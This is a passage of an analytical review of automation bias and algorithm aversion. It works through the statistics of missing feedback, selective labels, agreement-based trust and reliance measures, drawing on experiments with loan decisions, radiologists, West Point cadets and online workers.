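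If an aid were wrong 5 percent of the time, a user would need 59 cases to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one error. At an error rate of 1 percent, the user would need 299. A perfect record over 20 cases rules out very little, since an aid that is wrong 14 percent of the time would still get 20 cases in a row right about once in every 20 attempts.

Knowing the overall error rate is also less useful than knowing when errors occur. Suppose an aid is wrong on half the cases of one unusual type, which makes up a tenth of the work, and right on all the others. Its overall error rate is 5 percent, but a user would have to work through about 200 cases to see 20 of the unusual type, and would also have to notice what those cases had in common. Until then, the user is likely to trust the aid on those cases because of its overall record. Lu and Yin warn about this kind of overgeneralization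 because the accuracy of machine learning models often varies between types of data.

In the life-support simulation, a single early failure made people check the aid more carefully for the rest of the session. Many users of a reliable aid would go weeks before seeing such a failure.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Waiting does not help when a decision prevents people from seeing the outcome that would reveal an error. Selective labels are outcomes that people can see for only one of the possible decisions. Lending is the standard example, since a lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them.

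Suppose an aid assesses 1,000 loan applicants, and the lender follows all of its advice.

| The aid's advice | Applicants | Would repay | Would default | What the lender sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lend | 800 | 760 | 40 | Every outcome |
| Refuse | 200 | 60 | 140 | Nothing |

The lender sees 760 of 800 loans repaid and concludes that the aid is right 95 percent of the time. Over all 1,000 applicants, the aid was right about 900, which is 90 percent. Of the 200 people it advised the lender to refuse, 30 percent would have repaid. The lender never learns this, and another 10,000 applicants would only make it more confident in the 95 percent figure.

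The visible record does not show that the aid has any skill. Suppose instead that only 50 of the 1,000 applicants would default, 40 among the 800 who got loans and 10 among the 200 who did not. Both groups then have a default rate of 5 percent, so the aid has done no better than random selection, and 190 of its 200 refusals were mistakes. The lender would still see 95 percent of its loans repaid. A high success rate among all applicants can make almost any selection method look good, and Einhorn and Hogarth thought this was one way people became overconfident.

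The same thing happens in hospitals if doctors biopsy only the patients whom an aid flags. The biopsies expose false alarms, but a tumor that the aid missed may go undetected until much later. These doctors would learn a good deal about their commission errors but almost nothing about their omission errors.

The lender could find out more by giving loans to some of the people the aid rejects. If it lent to 20 of the 200, chosen at random, it could expect about 14 to default and six to repay. The defaults would be expensive and the answer would still be rough, since six out of 20 is consistent with a true repayment rate anywhere from 12 to 54 percent. An individual loan officer has even less reason to try, because the 14 bad loans would appear on the officer's record, while nobody would hear about the good customers the officer turned away.

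Einhorn and Hogarth describe the same dilemma in their review *Behavioral Decision Theory* (1981). A waiter in a busy restaurant believes he can tell which customers will tip well, and he gives them better service. They do tip well, but perhaps only because of the service. To find out, he would have to give poor service to some customers he expects to tip well and good service to some he doesn't. If his judgment is sound, the experiment costs him money, so he might reasonably prefer not to find out, as might a lender.

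### Agreement as a substitute for the right answer

People who never learn the right answer still know whether the aid agreed with them. If they are fairly good at the task, they can learn something about the aid's accuracy from this, since an aid that is usually right will usually agree with them. How much they can learn depends on how good they are.

Take a series of yes/no questions. The person is right with probability *h*, the aid is right with probability *a*, and their mistakes are independent, meaning that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more or less likely. They agree when both are right, which has probability *ha*. They also agree when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − *h*)(1 − *a*), because a yes/no question has only one wrong answer. The total chance of agreement is:

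*ha* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *a*)

Someone who is right 60 percent of the time will agree on 58 percent of questions (0.54 + 0.04) with an aid that is right 90 percent of the time, and on 50 percent (0.30 + 0.20) with a useless aid that is right half the time. The 40-point difference in accuracy produces only an 8-point difference in agreement. Telling the good aid from the useless one would take about 300 questions by the usual statistical standard of a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference.

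For someone who is right 95 percent of the time, the two rates of agreement are 86 percent and 50 percent, and about 13 questions are enough. So experts, who need an aid least, can judge it well by how often it agrees with them, while people who are struggling can judge it only very poorly this way.

The formula has two other consequences. First, agreement changes with the aid's accuracy at a rate of 2*h* − 1, which is zero for someone who is guessing and negative on questions that people usually get wrong, where a better aid will disagree with them more. Second, even a perfect aid agrees with people only as often as they are right. Someone who is right 60 percent of the time and treats agreement as a measure of accuracy would estimate a perfect aid's accuracy at 60 percent, and could never discover that it was better than they were.

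Pescetelli and Yeung (2019), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, derive the same formula and propose that people may get around its limits by giving more weight to agreement when they feel sure of their own answer. If someone is right 60 percent of the time overall but 95 percent of the time when they feel sure, they learn more from a few disagreements on the sure cases than from hundreds on the rest. This works only if their confidence is a good guide to when they are right.

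The two researchers tested the idea with 46 volunteers, who saw two boxes of dots for 160 milliseconds and judged which contained more. The computer adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 71 percent of the time. After answering, participants heard the opinion of one of four virtual advisors, each presented as a recorded voice with a photograph, and could then revise their answer. Two of the advisors were right 80 percent of the time and the other two 60 percent. Half of the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback on individual answers.

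Participants without feedback were still influenced more by the accurate advisors. According to the formula, the accurate advisors would have agreed with them about 62 percent of the time and the inaccurate ones about 54 percent, so agreement was only a small clue. It helped that participants met each advisor 100 times and that some advisors sounded sure only when they were right. The groups with and without feedback did not differ significantly, although with 23 people in each, the study could easily have missed a difference. The result counts against any claim that people learn nothing without being told the right answer. They can learn a fair amount, provided that their mistakes and the advisor's are independent.

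### When people and machines make the same mistakes

That condition often fails. An AI system that learns from past human decisions can pick up the biases behind them, and a person and a machine working from the same incomplete file may make the same mistake. Suppose a person and an aid are each right 70 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they will agree on 58 percent of yes/no questions. If they make exactly the same mistakes, they will agree on all of them, even though the aid is no more accurate and can no longer correct the person.

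Lu and Yin recreated this situation in an experiment with 301 online workers. Participants read a profile of someone who had been on a speed date and predicted whether that person wanted to see their date again. They then saw a model's prediction and gave a final answer. A correct answer on one randomly chosen question earned them a $1 bonus, but nobody told them how accurate they or the model had been.

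The first 20 questions were ones on which people in an earlier study had felt confident. The popular answer was right on 14 of them and wrong on the other six. Each participant saw one of three models, all of which were also right on 14 questions. The first model always gave the popular answer, so it repeated all six mistakes. The second gave it on 14 questions and the third on only eight. The third model was right on all six questions that most people got wrong, which made it the most useful as a second opinion.

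Participants then answered ten questions on which people tended to feel unsure, and all three models gave the same advice. People relied most on the model that had agreed with them most, and they rated that model as more accurate and competent, although it was no more accurate than the others. Reliance rates at the highest and lowest levels of agreement differed by about half a standard deviation, a medium-sized effect. Reliance rose with earlier agreement whether the model was right or wrong.

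Pescetelli and Yeung separated agreement from accuracy more completely in a second experiment, with 46 new participants and the same dot task. The table shows the design of the four advisors, using an example of ten questions in which the participant gets seven right. The last two columns, calculated from the design, give the chance that the participant's first answer was right, given the advisor's answer.

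| Advisor | Agreed when the participant was right | Agreed when the participant was wrong | Participant right, if the advisor agreed | Participant right, if the advisor disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% accurate, 80% agreement | 6.5 of 7 | 1.5 of 3 | 81% | 25% |
| 80% accurate, 60% agreement | 5.5 of 7 | 0.5 of 3 | 92% | 38% |
| 60% accurate, 80% agreement | 5.5 of 7 | 2.5 of 3 | 69% | 75% |
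| 60% accurate, 60% agreement | 4.5 of 7 | 1.5 of 3 | 75% | 63% |

Participants started with a 70 percent chance of being right, and agreement from the inaccurate advisor who usually agreed with them should have made them slightly less confident. Yet participants without feedback reported more trust in the advisors who usually agreed with them, and their ratings showed no effect of accuracy. With feedback, accuracy had a large effect on trust, and agreement still had a smaller one.

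Participants' behavior was less clear-cut than their ratings. Even without feedback, accurate advisors had somewhat more influence on their final answers, and the effects of accuracy and agreement on influence did not differ significantly between the two groups. Participants may have learned something about advisors' accuracy from their own confidence without expressing it in their ratings.

In a third experiment, with 48 people in the analysis, the advisors were equally accurate and agreed with participants equally often overall, but differed in when they agreed. One tended to agree when participants were right and felt sure, as someone with the same biases might. Another tended to agree when participants were right but unsure, which is when support is most useful. Participants who received feedback trusted the second advisor more. Those without feedback tended to rate the first higher,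 though the difference was not statistically significant. They did trust the first advisor clearly more than a neutral one.

These experiments used friendly voices and photographs of people, so they are more direct evidence about human advisors than about machines. Lu and Yin's results suggest that something similar happens with machines. But their participants were online workers predicting the results of speed dates, and experts with more at stake might behave differently.

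Showing people a single accuracy figure changed this pattern. In another of Lu and Yin's experiments, 466 people saw the model's overall score on the first 20 questions, either 50 or 80 percent, before answering the last ten. They relied more on the model with the higher score, and how often it had agreed with them earlier no longer had a significant effect of its own. If anything, people relied slightly less on an 80 percent model that had usually agreed with them than on one that had often disagreed.

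Lu and Yin suggest that the score made some people doubt themselves, and the arithmetic supports this. If someone learns that a model was right 80 percent of the time, and they disagreed with it on half of the questions, they were right on at most 70 percent. If they agreed with it on 80 percent of the questions, they could have been right every time.

Lu and Yin's last experiment gave its 402 participants no accuracy figures. Confident disagreement with the model made people rely on it less if they had agreed with it mainly on questions they felt sure about, but made no difference if they had agreed mainly on questions they felt unsure about. People who feel unsure may therefore ignore one of the few signs that the model is wrong. This finding is less secure than the others because the rates of agreement were unequal, so Lu and Yin had to limit the analysis to 308 people who had agreed with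 the model on no more than eight of 12 questions. Selecting people by their responses loses part of the benefit of random assignment.

### When the recorded answer is wrong

In practice, people often compare an aid with a recorded answer that is itself wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on unpublished research problems in theoretical physics and automatically marked only their final answers. With this kind of marking, a system that solves a problem correctly still loses the point if the recorded solution is wrong. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) found many such cases in other physics tests. Experts audited six sets of problems, found flaws in all of them, and traced 63 percent of the error cases they examined to mistakes in the test materials.

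The formula for agreement also applies here, with the recorded answers in place of the person's. If an aid is right 95 percent of the time on yes/no questions, the recorded answers are right 90 percent of the time, and the mistakes are independent, the aid will appear right only 86 percent of the time. Even a perfect aid would appear right only 90 percent of the time. Users who trusted this record would rely on the aid too little.

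The error is in the opposite direction when the aid influences the recorded answers. Suppose a hospital compares an aid's readings with the final diagnoses of doctors who saw those readings first. The aid is right in 90 of 100 cases. The doctors accept all of its correct readings and half of its ten wrong ones, so the final diagnoses match the aid in 95 cases, and the hospital records the aid's accuracy as 95 percent. If the doctors accepted every reading, the recorded accuracy would be 100 percent. The hospital therefore finds less evidence of over-reliance as over-reliance increases.

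The missing errors are in the cases where the aid and the doctors agreed, so reviewing the cases where they disagreed would not reveal them. The hospital would need some diagnoses from doctors who had not seen the aid's reading, or from a later test that did not depend on it.

### Why missing feedback can also make people rely too little

People who never learn the right answer might just as easily go on trusting a good aid too little as too much, and there is evidence that some trust it too little. In *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, Sieck and Arkes (2005) asked people to judge from five facts whether a prospective juror favored physician-assisted suicide. Participants could consult an equation that was right 77 percent of the time. They rarely looked at it, did worse than it, and were highly overconfident. Sieck and Arkes attribute this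 neglect to overconfidence rather than missing feedback, but people who seldom consult an aid also have little chance to discover how good it is.

Bad luck can have a similar effect. Hogarth and colleagues describe a "hot stove" effect, in which people avoid whatever turned out badly before and so never find out whether the bad experience was typical. With an aid that is wrong 5 percent of the time, about 23 percent of users will see at least one error in their first five cases. Those who give up on it then will remember an aid that was wrong at least one time in five. Luckier users who began by trusting the aid too much will keep using it and eventually see its errors, if the outcomes are visible. Experience therefore corrects too much trust more readily than too little when errors are easy to see and people can stop using the aid.

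An unrepresentative set of examples can do the same damage. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) studied 234 people who used an AI system to spot fake hotel reviews without knowing how accurate it was. Some of them first did an exercise with eight reviews, in which they looked for faults in the system's advice and explanations and then learned whether the advice was correct. The exercise was meant to teach them when to rely on the system, but they relied on it less and became no better at estimating its performance. He and colleagues think seeing the system's weaknesses early may have put people off. The advice was wrong in four of the eight examples, so anyone who took them as a fair sample would have concluded the system was no better than guessing.

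When errors stay hidden, people have little reason to change their initial opinion of the aid. Over-reliance should then last longest among people who start out assuming the aid is right, especially if most decisions turn out well or the aid shares their biases. Under-reliance should last longest among people who start with doubts, or who are less accurate than the aid but judge it by how often it agrees with them.

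Both mistakes can persist in the same office because a loan officer never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. An officer who follows every refusal the aid recommends has no reason to trust those refusals less, even though some of the applicants would have repaid. If the officer also distrusts the aid's approvals and turns down 100 of the 800 applicants it recommends, about 95 of them would have repaid, but the officer won't see this, so these refusals do nothing to correct the distrust.

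## The view that much reliance on machines is reasonable

Some researchers doubt that following wrong advice needs a special explanation. On this third view, many of the errors that others blame on inattention or missing feedback are to be expected under a sensible policy of relying on the machine. A loan officer who accepts every refusal a good scoring system recommends may be making the best possible use of it, even though some of the refused applicants would have repaid.

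### Following the more accurate source

The argument is about people who cannot tell which of the aid's answers are wrong. Suppose the aid is right with probability *a*, and a person working alone is right with probability *h*. If the person follows the aid in a share *q* of cases, picked without any insight into where it fails, the expected share of right answers is:

*qa* + (1 − *q*)*h*

Whenever *a* is larger than *h*, this total rises with *q*, so the best policy is to follow the aid every time.

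Machines can be much more accurate than people. In the study behind Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), a diagnostic system and general physicians worked separately through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests. The system found the expected diagnosis in 83 percent of the hardest cases, which came from a set of 304 in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians found it in 36 percent with textbooks and online references, and in 22 percent without.

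At those rates, a physician who always followed the system would be right in 83 of 100 such cases. One who followed it in a random half of the cases would be right in about 60. One who followed it 83 percent of the time, to match its accuracy, would be right in 75.

The physician who always follows the system still makes 17 commission errors. If the system's mistakes and the physician's are independent, the physician would have been right alone in about six of those cases, which an experimenter would record as negative consultations. But always following the system also corrects about 53 of the physician's own mistakes. To do better by overruling the system, the physician would have to distinguish the six cases from the 53. Overruling it when in doubt would break even only if doubt were almost nine times as likely in each of the six cases as in each of the 53.

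On more typical emergency cases, where the system scored 80 percent and physicians 47 percent, doubt would have to be about four and a half times as common. EconoTimes notes that specialist teams did not take part in the study. The physicians who did never saw the system's answers, so the figures illustrate the arithmetic but do not measure what doctors do with advice.

### When checking is worth the trouble

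People can also check the advice before deciding. A check helps only if the advice is wrong, which has probability *e*, and if the check finds the error, which has probability *d*. It then avoids a loss *L*. The expected gain from one check is these three multiplied together, so checking pays when the gain exceeds the cost of the check, *c*:

*e* × *d* × *L* > *c*

The table gives two worked examples, both invented. In one, a clerk uses software that reads the amounts on invoices. In the other, a nurse uses software that suggests drug doses.

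| | Invoice amounts | Drug doses |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the advice is wrong (*e*) | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Chance that a check finds the error (*d*) | 90% | 90% |
| Loss avoided (*L*) | $60 | $20,000 |
| Expected gain from a check | $0.27 | $90 |
| Cost of a check (*c*) | $1 | $5 |
| Does checking pay? | No | Yes |

Although the two aids are equally accurate, only the nurse should check their advice. Over 10,000 invoices, checking everything would cost the clerk $10,000 and catch about 45 of the 50 errors, saving $2,700. A clerk who never checks is therefore $7,300 better off. But that clerk also accepts every wrong amount, so an experiment that counted only agreement with wrong advice would give the clerk the worst possible score for automation bias.

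The value of *d* matters as much as the error rate. In the experiment with greenhouse gas figures, checking was less than half as useful for catching mistakes that required knowledge of the reporting rules as it was for catching garbled numbers.

The formula also assumes that a check never does harm. Suppose that one check in 100 leads the nurse to replace a correct dose with a wrong one that is just as costly. These mistakes would cost an average of about $199 per check, more than twice the $90 gained by checking. Checking would pay only if the nurse wrongly overruled a correct dose less than about once in 230 checks. When an aid is very accurate, in almost every case the user can only make things worse, so a careful but fallible checker can do more damage than a careless one.

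### Complacent compared with what?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made a similar argument about monitoring in *Attention and Complacency* (2000). Researchers had usually inferred complacency from missed failures. Moray and Inagaki objected that an operator with many instruments cannot watch them all at once. The best strategy is to look most often at the instruments that change or fail most often, or whose failures do the most harm, and to leave the reliable ones unchecked for long stretches.

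An operator who follows the optimal monitoring schedule will still miss some faults. If a fault shows on a gauge for 10 seconds, and the optimal schedule allows a glance at that gauge every 30 seconds, a perfect operator will miss two faults in three. Moray and Inagaki concluded that researchers can call someone complacent only after working out the optimal rate of monitoring and showing that the person looked less often than that. Someone who looks more often than the optimal rate is making the opposite mistake, excessive skepticism.

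Manzey and colleagues partly answered this objection in their life-support simulation by comparing what participants opened with the readings needed to verify a diagnosis. But that standard is appropriate only if every diagnosis deserves a full check. Participants in the laboratory were told to check every diagnosis fully, but in a workplace someone would first have to show that the expected benefit of doing so outweighed the time and effort.

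Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004) that labels such as "complacency" rename the behavior they are supposed to explain. An investigator might say that a crew missed a warning because it was complacent, then cite the missed warning as evidence of complacency. Dekker and Hollnagel also complained that no observation could prove such labels wrong, and they wanted researchers to break them down into measurable parts.

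This is a fair criticism of many accident reports, and of any experiment that infers the bias from the error alone. It is weaker against research that measures attention separately from the error, as the life-support simulation did. Parasuraman and two colleagues similarly defended these concepts in 2008, arguing that researchers could measure them and use them to predict performance.

### People who rely too little

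If following a better source is usually sensible, ignoring it may be a worse mistake than relying on it too much. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to make forecasts, such as how well business school applicants would do as students. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or on a statistical model's. People who had seen the model make forecasts, and therefore mistakes, were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even when they had seen it do better than a human forecaster.

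A similar loss of confidence was useful in the life-support simulation. Whether such a loss helps or hurts depends on how good the aid is compared with its user.

Algorithm aversion is not universal. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) cites work by Logg and colleagues in which people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from a person. It also notes that experts may discount algorithms more than laypeople do.

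In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues had professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions. The system was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not make them more accurate on average. They mistakenly gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own readings, and treated the two as independent even though both came from the same image. The predictions improved their accuracy when the system's confidence was high and reduced it when its confidence was low. The study concluded that hospitals would usually do better to give a case to either the AI or a radiologist than to have a radiologist decide with the AI's help.

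People with an AI often do better than they would alone but worse than the AI would alone. In-Mind's essay *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* lists examples from baggage screening, face matching, sports betting and fake reviews. It suggests that people underestimate the AI, even after seeing its accuracy figures, and trust human judgment more. They also want to contribute, because simply approving the machine's answer feels wrong to the person responsible for the decision.

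Overconfidence is another possible cause. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju gave 249 people logic questions with four possible answers. Participants answered alone, saw an AI system's suggestion, and could then change their answer. The system was right on two-thirds of the questions. Participants' final answers were right 57 percent of the time, so they would have gained almost ten percentage points by accepting every suggestion.

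After the first six questions, participants estimated how many they had answered correctly. The researchers then compared people whose estimates were too low, accurate or too high.

| Estimate of own score | Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing with it | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | 50% | 72% |
| Accurate | 53% | 61% |
| Too high | 32% | 45% |

He and colleagues conclude that people who overrate themselves rely too little on AI. That may be so, but the researchers grouped people using the same scores they then compared. Someone who rejected good advice got fewer questions right, and was therefore more likely to have overestimated their score. Rejecting the advice could have caused the overestimate as easily as the overestimate caused the rejection. People who overrated themselves also usually abandoned their first answer when it was right and the AI was wrong.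 They kept it only 27 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for people with accurate estimates, although this difference was not statistically significant.

Some participants then worked through four questions with feedback and explanations of their mistakes. Afterward, the accuracy of those who had underrated themselves fell from 73 to 55 percent, while the accuracy of those who had overrated themselves rose from 46 to 51 percent, which was not a significant change. He et al. suggest that learning they were better than they thought may have made the first group feel superior to the AI. But people selected for unusually high or low scores tend to score closer to the average on the next test, with or without a lesson. Across all participants, the lesson had no significant effect on later performance.

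### Cadets, civilians and the aircraft test

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) measured both mistakes in the same experiment. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point took an online test. The researchers compared them with 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university, drawn from a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries.

Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten timed rounds with the aircraft partly hidden. In most rounds, they gave an answer, received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could then revise their answer. The instructions described each advisor as either extensively tested or still in testing. In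 fact, the advice was randomly right or wrong, each about half the time.

For the main comparison, Kahn and colleagues used only the five easier rounds, in which participants could work out the answer from the picture, and only advice from the AI. They coded each response by whether the participant switched to the recommended answer:

| | Switched to the AI's answer | Did not switch |
|---|---|---|
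| The AI was wrong | Automation bias | Correct reject |
| The AI was right | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |

Cadets showed automation bias in 3.9 percent of all rounds with AI advice (20 of 516), and the public in 9.0 percent (143 of 1,592). In rounds with wrong advice, the estimates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI. Algorithm aversion was far more common and almost equal in the two groups, at 44.4 percent for cadets and 45.1 percent for the public. Kahn and colleagues had predicted less aversion among cadets. They concluded that whatever protects cadets from following wrong advice does not make them more willing to accept right advice.

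The large aversion figures probably include many people who agreed with the AI from the start. Someone who answered correctly and then received correct advice had no reason to switch, and the coding has no separate category for that case. The number of rounds supports this reading. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, the expected number of rounds with AI advice is about 524, close to the 516 in the analysis. There should have been far fewer if the researchers had kept only rounds in which the AI contradicted the first answer.

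Cadets were right in 77 percent of practice rounds. If they did equally well before seeing the advice, they already agreed with roughly 200 of about 258 correct recommendations. That would leave about 30 real refusals among the 229 cases of "algorithm aversion", against 20 cases of accepting wrong advice, so the two mistakes would be much closer in number than they appear from the published percentages. The cadets would still have been reluctant to change their minds, turning down about half of the corrections they needed and accepting only about a tenth of the advice that would have misled them.

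These refusals may not have been mistakes. A cadet who is right 77 percent of the time gains nothing by deferring to advice that is right half the time, so the best policy was to ignore the AI. Members of the public were right in only 52 percent of practice rounds, so they lost almost nothing by following the advice. Neither group could have known how accurate the advice was, because the instructions described only how much testing the advisor had undergone. That description affected the cadets, who switched in 8.5 percent of all rounds when the advisor was well tested and 4.6 percent when it was not, but it made almost no difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues treat the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. It was a sensible use of the only clue available, although in this experiment the amount of testing did not indicate how accurate the advice was.

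The researchers think training is a likely reason the cadets showed automation bias less often than the public, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, knew more about AI, and took the test three years later. The design could not detect omission errors, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers.

### Workers with little reason to check

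The checking formula gives another reason to doubt some of the laboratory evidence. For online workers with no stake in the task, *L* is tiny and checking takes enough time to make *c* substantial, so accepting the machine's answer is the reasonable choice.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* supports this suspicion. Besides the studies of online workers, it describes two that found automation bias among people with relevant expertise, such as medical students, who were given tasks unlike their usual work, such as labeling medical articles by topic. Three more gave experts realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of the bias. These groups add up to ten studies, although the review lists nine. It also notes that most of the studies that found the bias asked for predictions, which are harder to check than judgments about the present. Poor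 motivation is therefore only one of several things that could have raised the rate of wrong answers. In the greenhouse gas experiment, however, a small bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference.

### What makes reliance reasonable

The case for following the more accurate source applies only to people who cannot tell when it is wrong. In Skitka's flight simulation, students knew that the gauges were accurate, so a gauge that contradicted the aid was decisive evidence that the aid was wrong, no matter how accurate the aid was overall.

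An average error rate can also hide the cases that are worth checking. Suppose 500 of the clerk's 10,000 invoices are handwritten, and 40 of the software's 50 errors are in those 500. The error rate for handwritten invoices is 8 percent, so the expected gain from checking one is $4.32, above the $1 cost. For the other 9,500, the expected gain is about six cents. By checking only the handwritten invoices, the clerk would spend $500 and save about $2,160. A clerk who knew only the overall error rate of 0.5 percent would have left all the handwritten invoices unchecked.

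People also need grounds for believing that the aid is accurate. If the invoice software were wrong 5 percent of the time instead of 0.5 percent, checking every invoice would save money, but a clerk who had never checked could not tell which rate was true. The formula includes only the value of the error a check might catch in that one case, not the information the check gives about the aid. Two hundred checks would cost $200 and turn up about one error at the lower rate and about nine at the higher. At the higher rate, checking all 10,000 invoices would save about $17,000 after the cost of the checks.

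## Can automation bias be inferred from how people rely on advice?

Automation bias is a way of reaching decisions, but records usually show only the decisions, so researchers have to infer the bias from what people accept and reject. For example, an office's records might show that a clerk accepted all 10,000 amounts from the invoice software, including 50 wrong ones. The clerk may never have looked at an invoice, may have misread some, or may have decided that checking would cost the office more than it saved.

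To infer automation bias from reliance, researchers first need to show that people relied on the aid too much, given how accurate it was and what they could have known. They then need to show that people did this because they let the aid's answer replace other information. Most of the common measures cover only part of the first step.

### What the common measures count

| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
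|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Final answers that match the aid's | Whether the person would have given the same answer alone |
| Reliance rate | Switches to the aid's answer, out of all cases in which the person first disagreed | Whether the advice was right |
| Weight of advice | How far a numerical estimate moves toward the advice | Whether the estimate got better |
| Negative consultations | Right first answers that people changed to wrong ones after seeing the advice | Mistakes that the advice corrected |
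| Relative AI reliance | Switches to right advice, out of all cases in which the first answer was wrong and the advice right | What people do with wrong advice |
| Relative self-reliance | Right first answers that people kept, out of all cases in which the first answer was right and the advice wrong | What people do with right advice |
| Process measures | The evidence people opened and the time they spent on it | Whether they took the evidence in |

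Raw agreement is the easiest measure to collect and the least informative. If a person and an aid are each right on 90 percent of yes/no questions and make independent mistakes, they will agree 82 percent of the time even if the person never sees the advice. Agreement is also a weak guide to decision quality. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of ten yes/no decisions in which the aid is right seven times and the person follows it seven times. That person could get all ten right, or only four, depending on which advice they followed.

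The reliance rate excludes cases in which the person already agreed with the aid. To calculate it, researchers need the person's own answer, so they usually ask for one before showing the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which used this two-step procedure. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people may stick to an answer once they have given it, and that many real jobs have no such first step. For example, a radiologist who sees the AI's reading along with the image never records an independent one. People may therefore rely on the same aid less in these experiments than they would at work.

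For numerical estimates, researchers often use the weight of advice:

(final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who starts at 20, sees advice of 40 and settles on 35 has moved 15 of the 20 points, a weight of 0.75. The weight is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and negative when someone moves away from the advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), which reports the experiment with pathologists, used a version that always falls between 0 and 1 but ignores direction. A person who moves from 20 to 10 after seeing advice of 40 still gets a score of 0.25, despite moving away from the advice.

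A positive weight on advice is not evidence of bias. When a person's own estimate and the advice are independent and equally accurate, the average of the two is usually better than either one, and averaging gives the advice a weight of 0.5.

Rosbach's experiment also shows why researchers should measure how much people change their answers without advice. The experts made their unaided estimates two weeks before the aided ones, and no group made both sets unaided. In some of the 38 negative consultations, the expert may simply have judged the same tissue differently the second time. The AI's estimate had almost as much weight in the statistical model as the expert's own first estimate, but some of that weight may not reflect the AI's influence. A second unaided estimate would also have tended to match the AI's, since both depend on the actual number of tumor cells.

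### Separating right advice from wrong advice

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) proposed two measures: relative AI reliance, which tracks whether people switch to the aid's answer when they should, and relative self-reliance, which tracks whether they keep their own answer when they should. Both exclude cases in which the person and the aid initially agreed. Under an older scheme that Raees and Papangelis describe, someone who gives a wrong answer, receives the same wrong answer from the aid and keeps it counts as over-reliant, even though the aid did not change their answer.

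*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that a test of whether people catch an AI system's errors must also measure whether they leave its correct output alone. Someone who rejects all advice will catch every error. One score can also rise while the other falls. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples made people more likely to accept correct advice but less likely to resist wrong advice.

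Schemmer and colleagues tried out their scores on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Each person judged 16 reviews, first alone and then with an AI system's advice. For half of the participants, the advice came with the most influential words highlighted.

| | Advice only | Advice with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice (relative AI reliance) | 29.6% | 38.9% |
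| Kept a right answer against wrong advice (relative self-reliance) | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Abandoned a right answer for wrong advice | 28.1% | 30.5% |

Schemmer and colleagues took the 71.9 percent as a sign that people could recognize wrong advice. The other figures do not support this. People who saw only the advice switched 29.6 percent of the time when it was right and 28.1 percent of the time when it was wrong, so they barely distinguished right advice from wrong. They kept most of their right answers because they seldom switched, whether the advice was right or wrong. If someone switches at random, the rate of switching to right advice and the rate of rejecting wrong advice add up to 100 percent, so only the excess over 100 is a sign of judgment. The excess was 1.5 points without highlighting and about 8 points with it.

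All of these scores treat advice as either accepted or rejected, which fits poorly with chatbots because people can edit the text they produce. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025) watched 34 people write answers to questions about employee benefits with a language model's help. Some kept their own correct answer and also added the model's text to it, even where the two conflicted.

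Direct evidence of how people reached a decision comes only from process measures, such as which readings people opened in the life-support simulation or how long they spent on each one. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the underlying evidence more said they relied on the AI less, while those who used its explanations more said they relied on it more. This is a correlation, so people may have turned to the evidence because they already had doubts. Self-reported reliance explained only about 18 percent of the variation in how often people agreed with the AI, which is a good reason to record behavior as well.

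### Comparing people with the best possible user

None of these scores measures how well a sensible person could have done. Without that comparison, the same results can look like too much reliance or too little. For example, people with an AI system often do worse than the system would alone, which suggests they should have followed it more. But when researchers go through the mistakes one by one, they find that people followed wrong advice in most of them, which suggests they should have followed it less.

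Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, blame this contradiction on the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which is following the aid when, and only when, it is right. Nobody can do that without knowing the answers. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, had already suggested judging people by their strategy, meaning whether they followed the aid when it was more likely to be right than they were, rather than by how each case turned out. Guo and colleagues turned this idea into a measure researchers can calculate.

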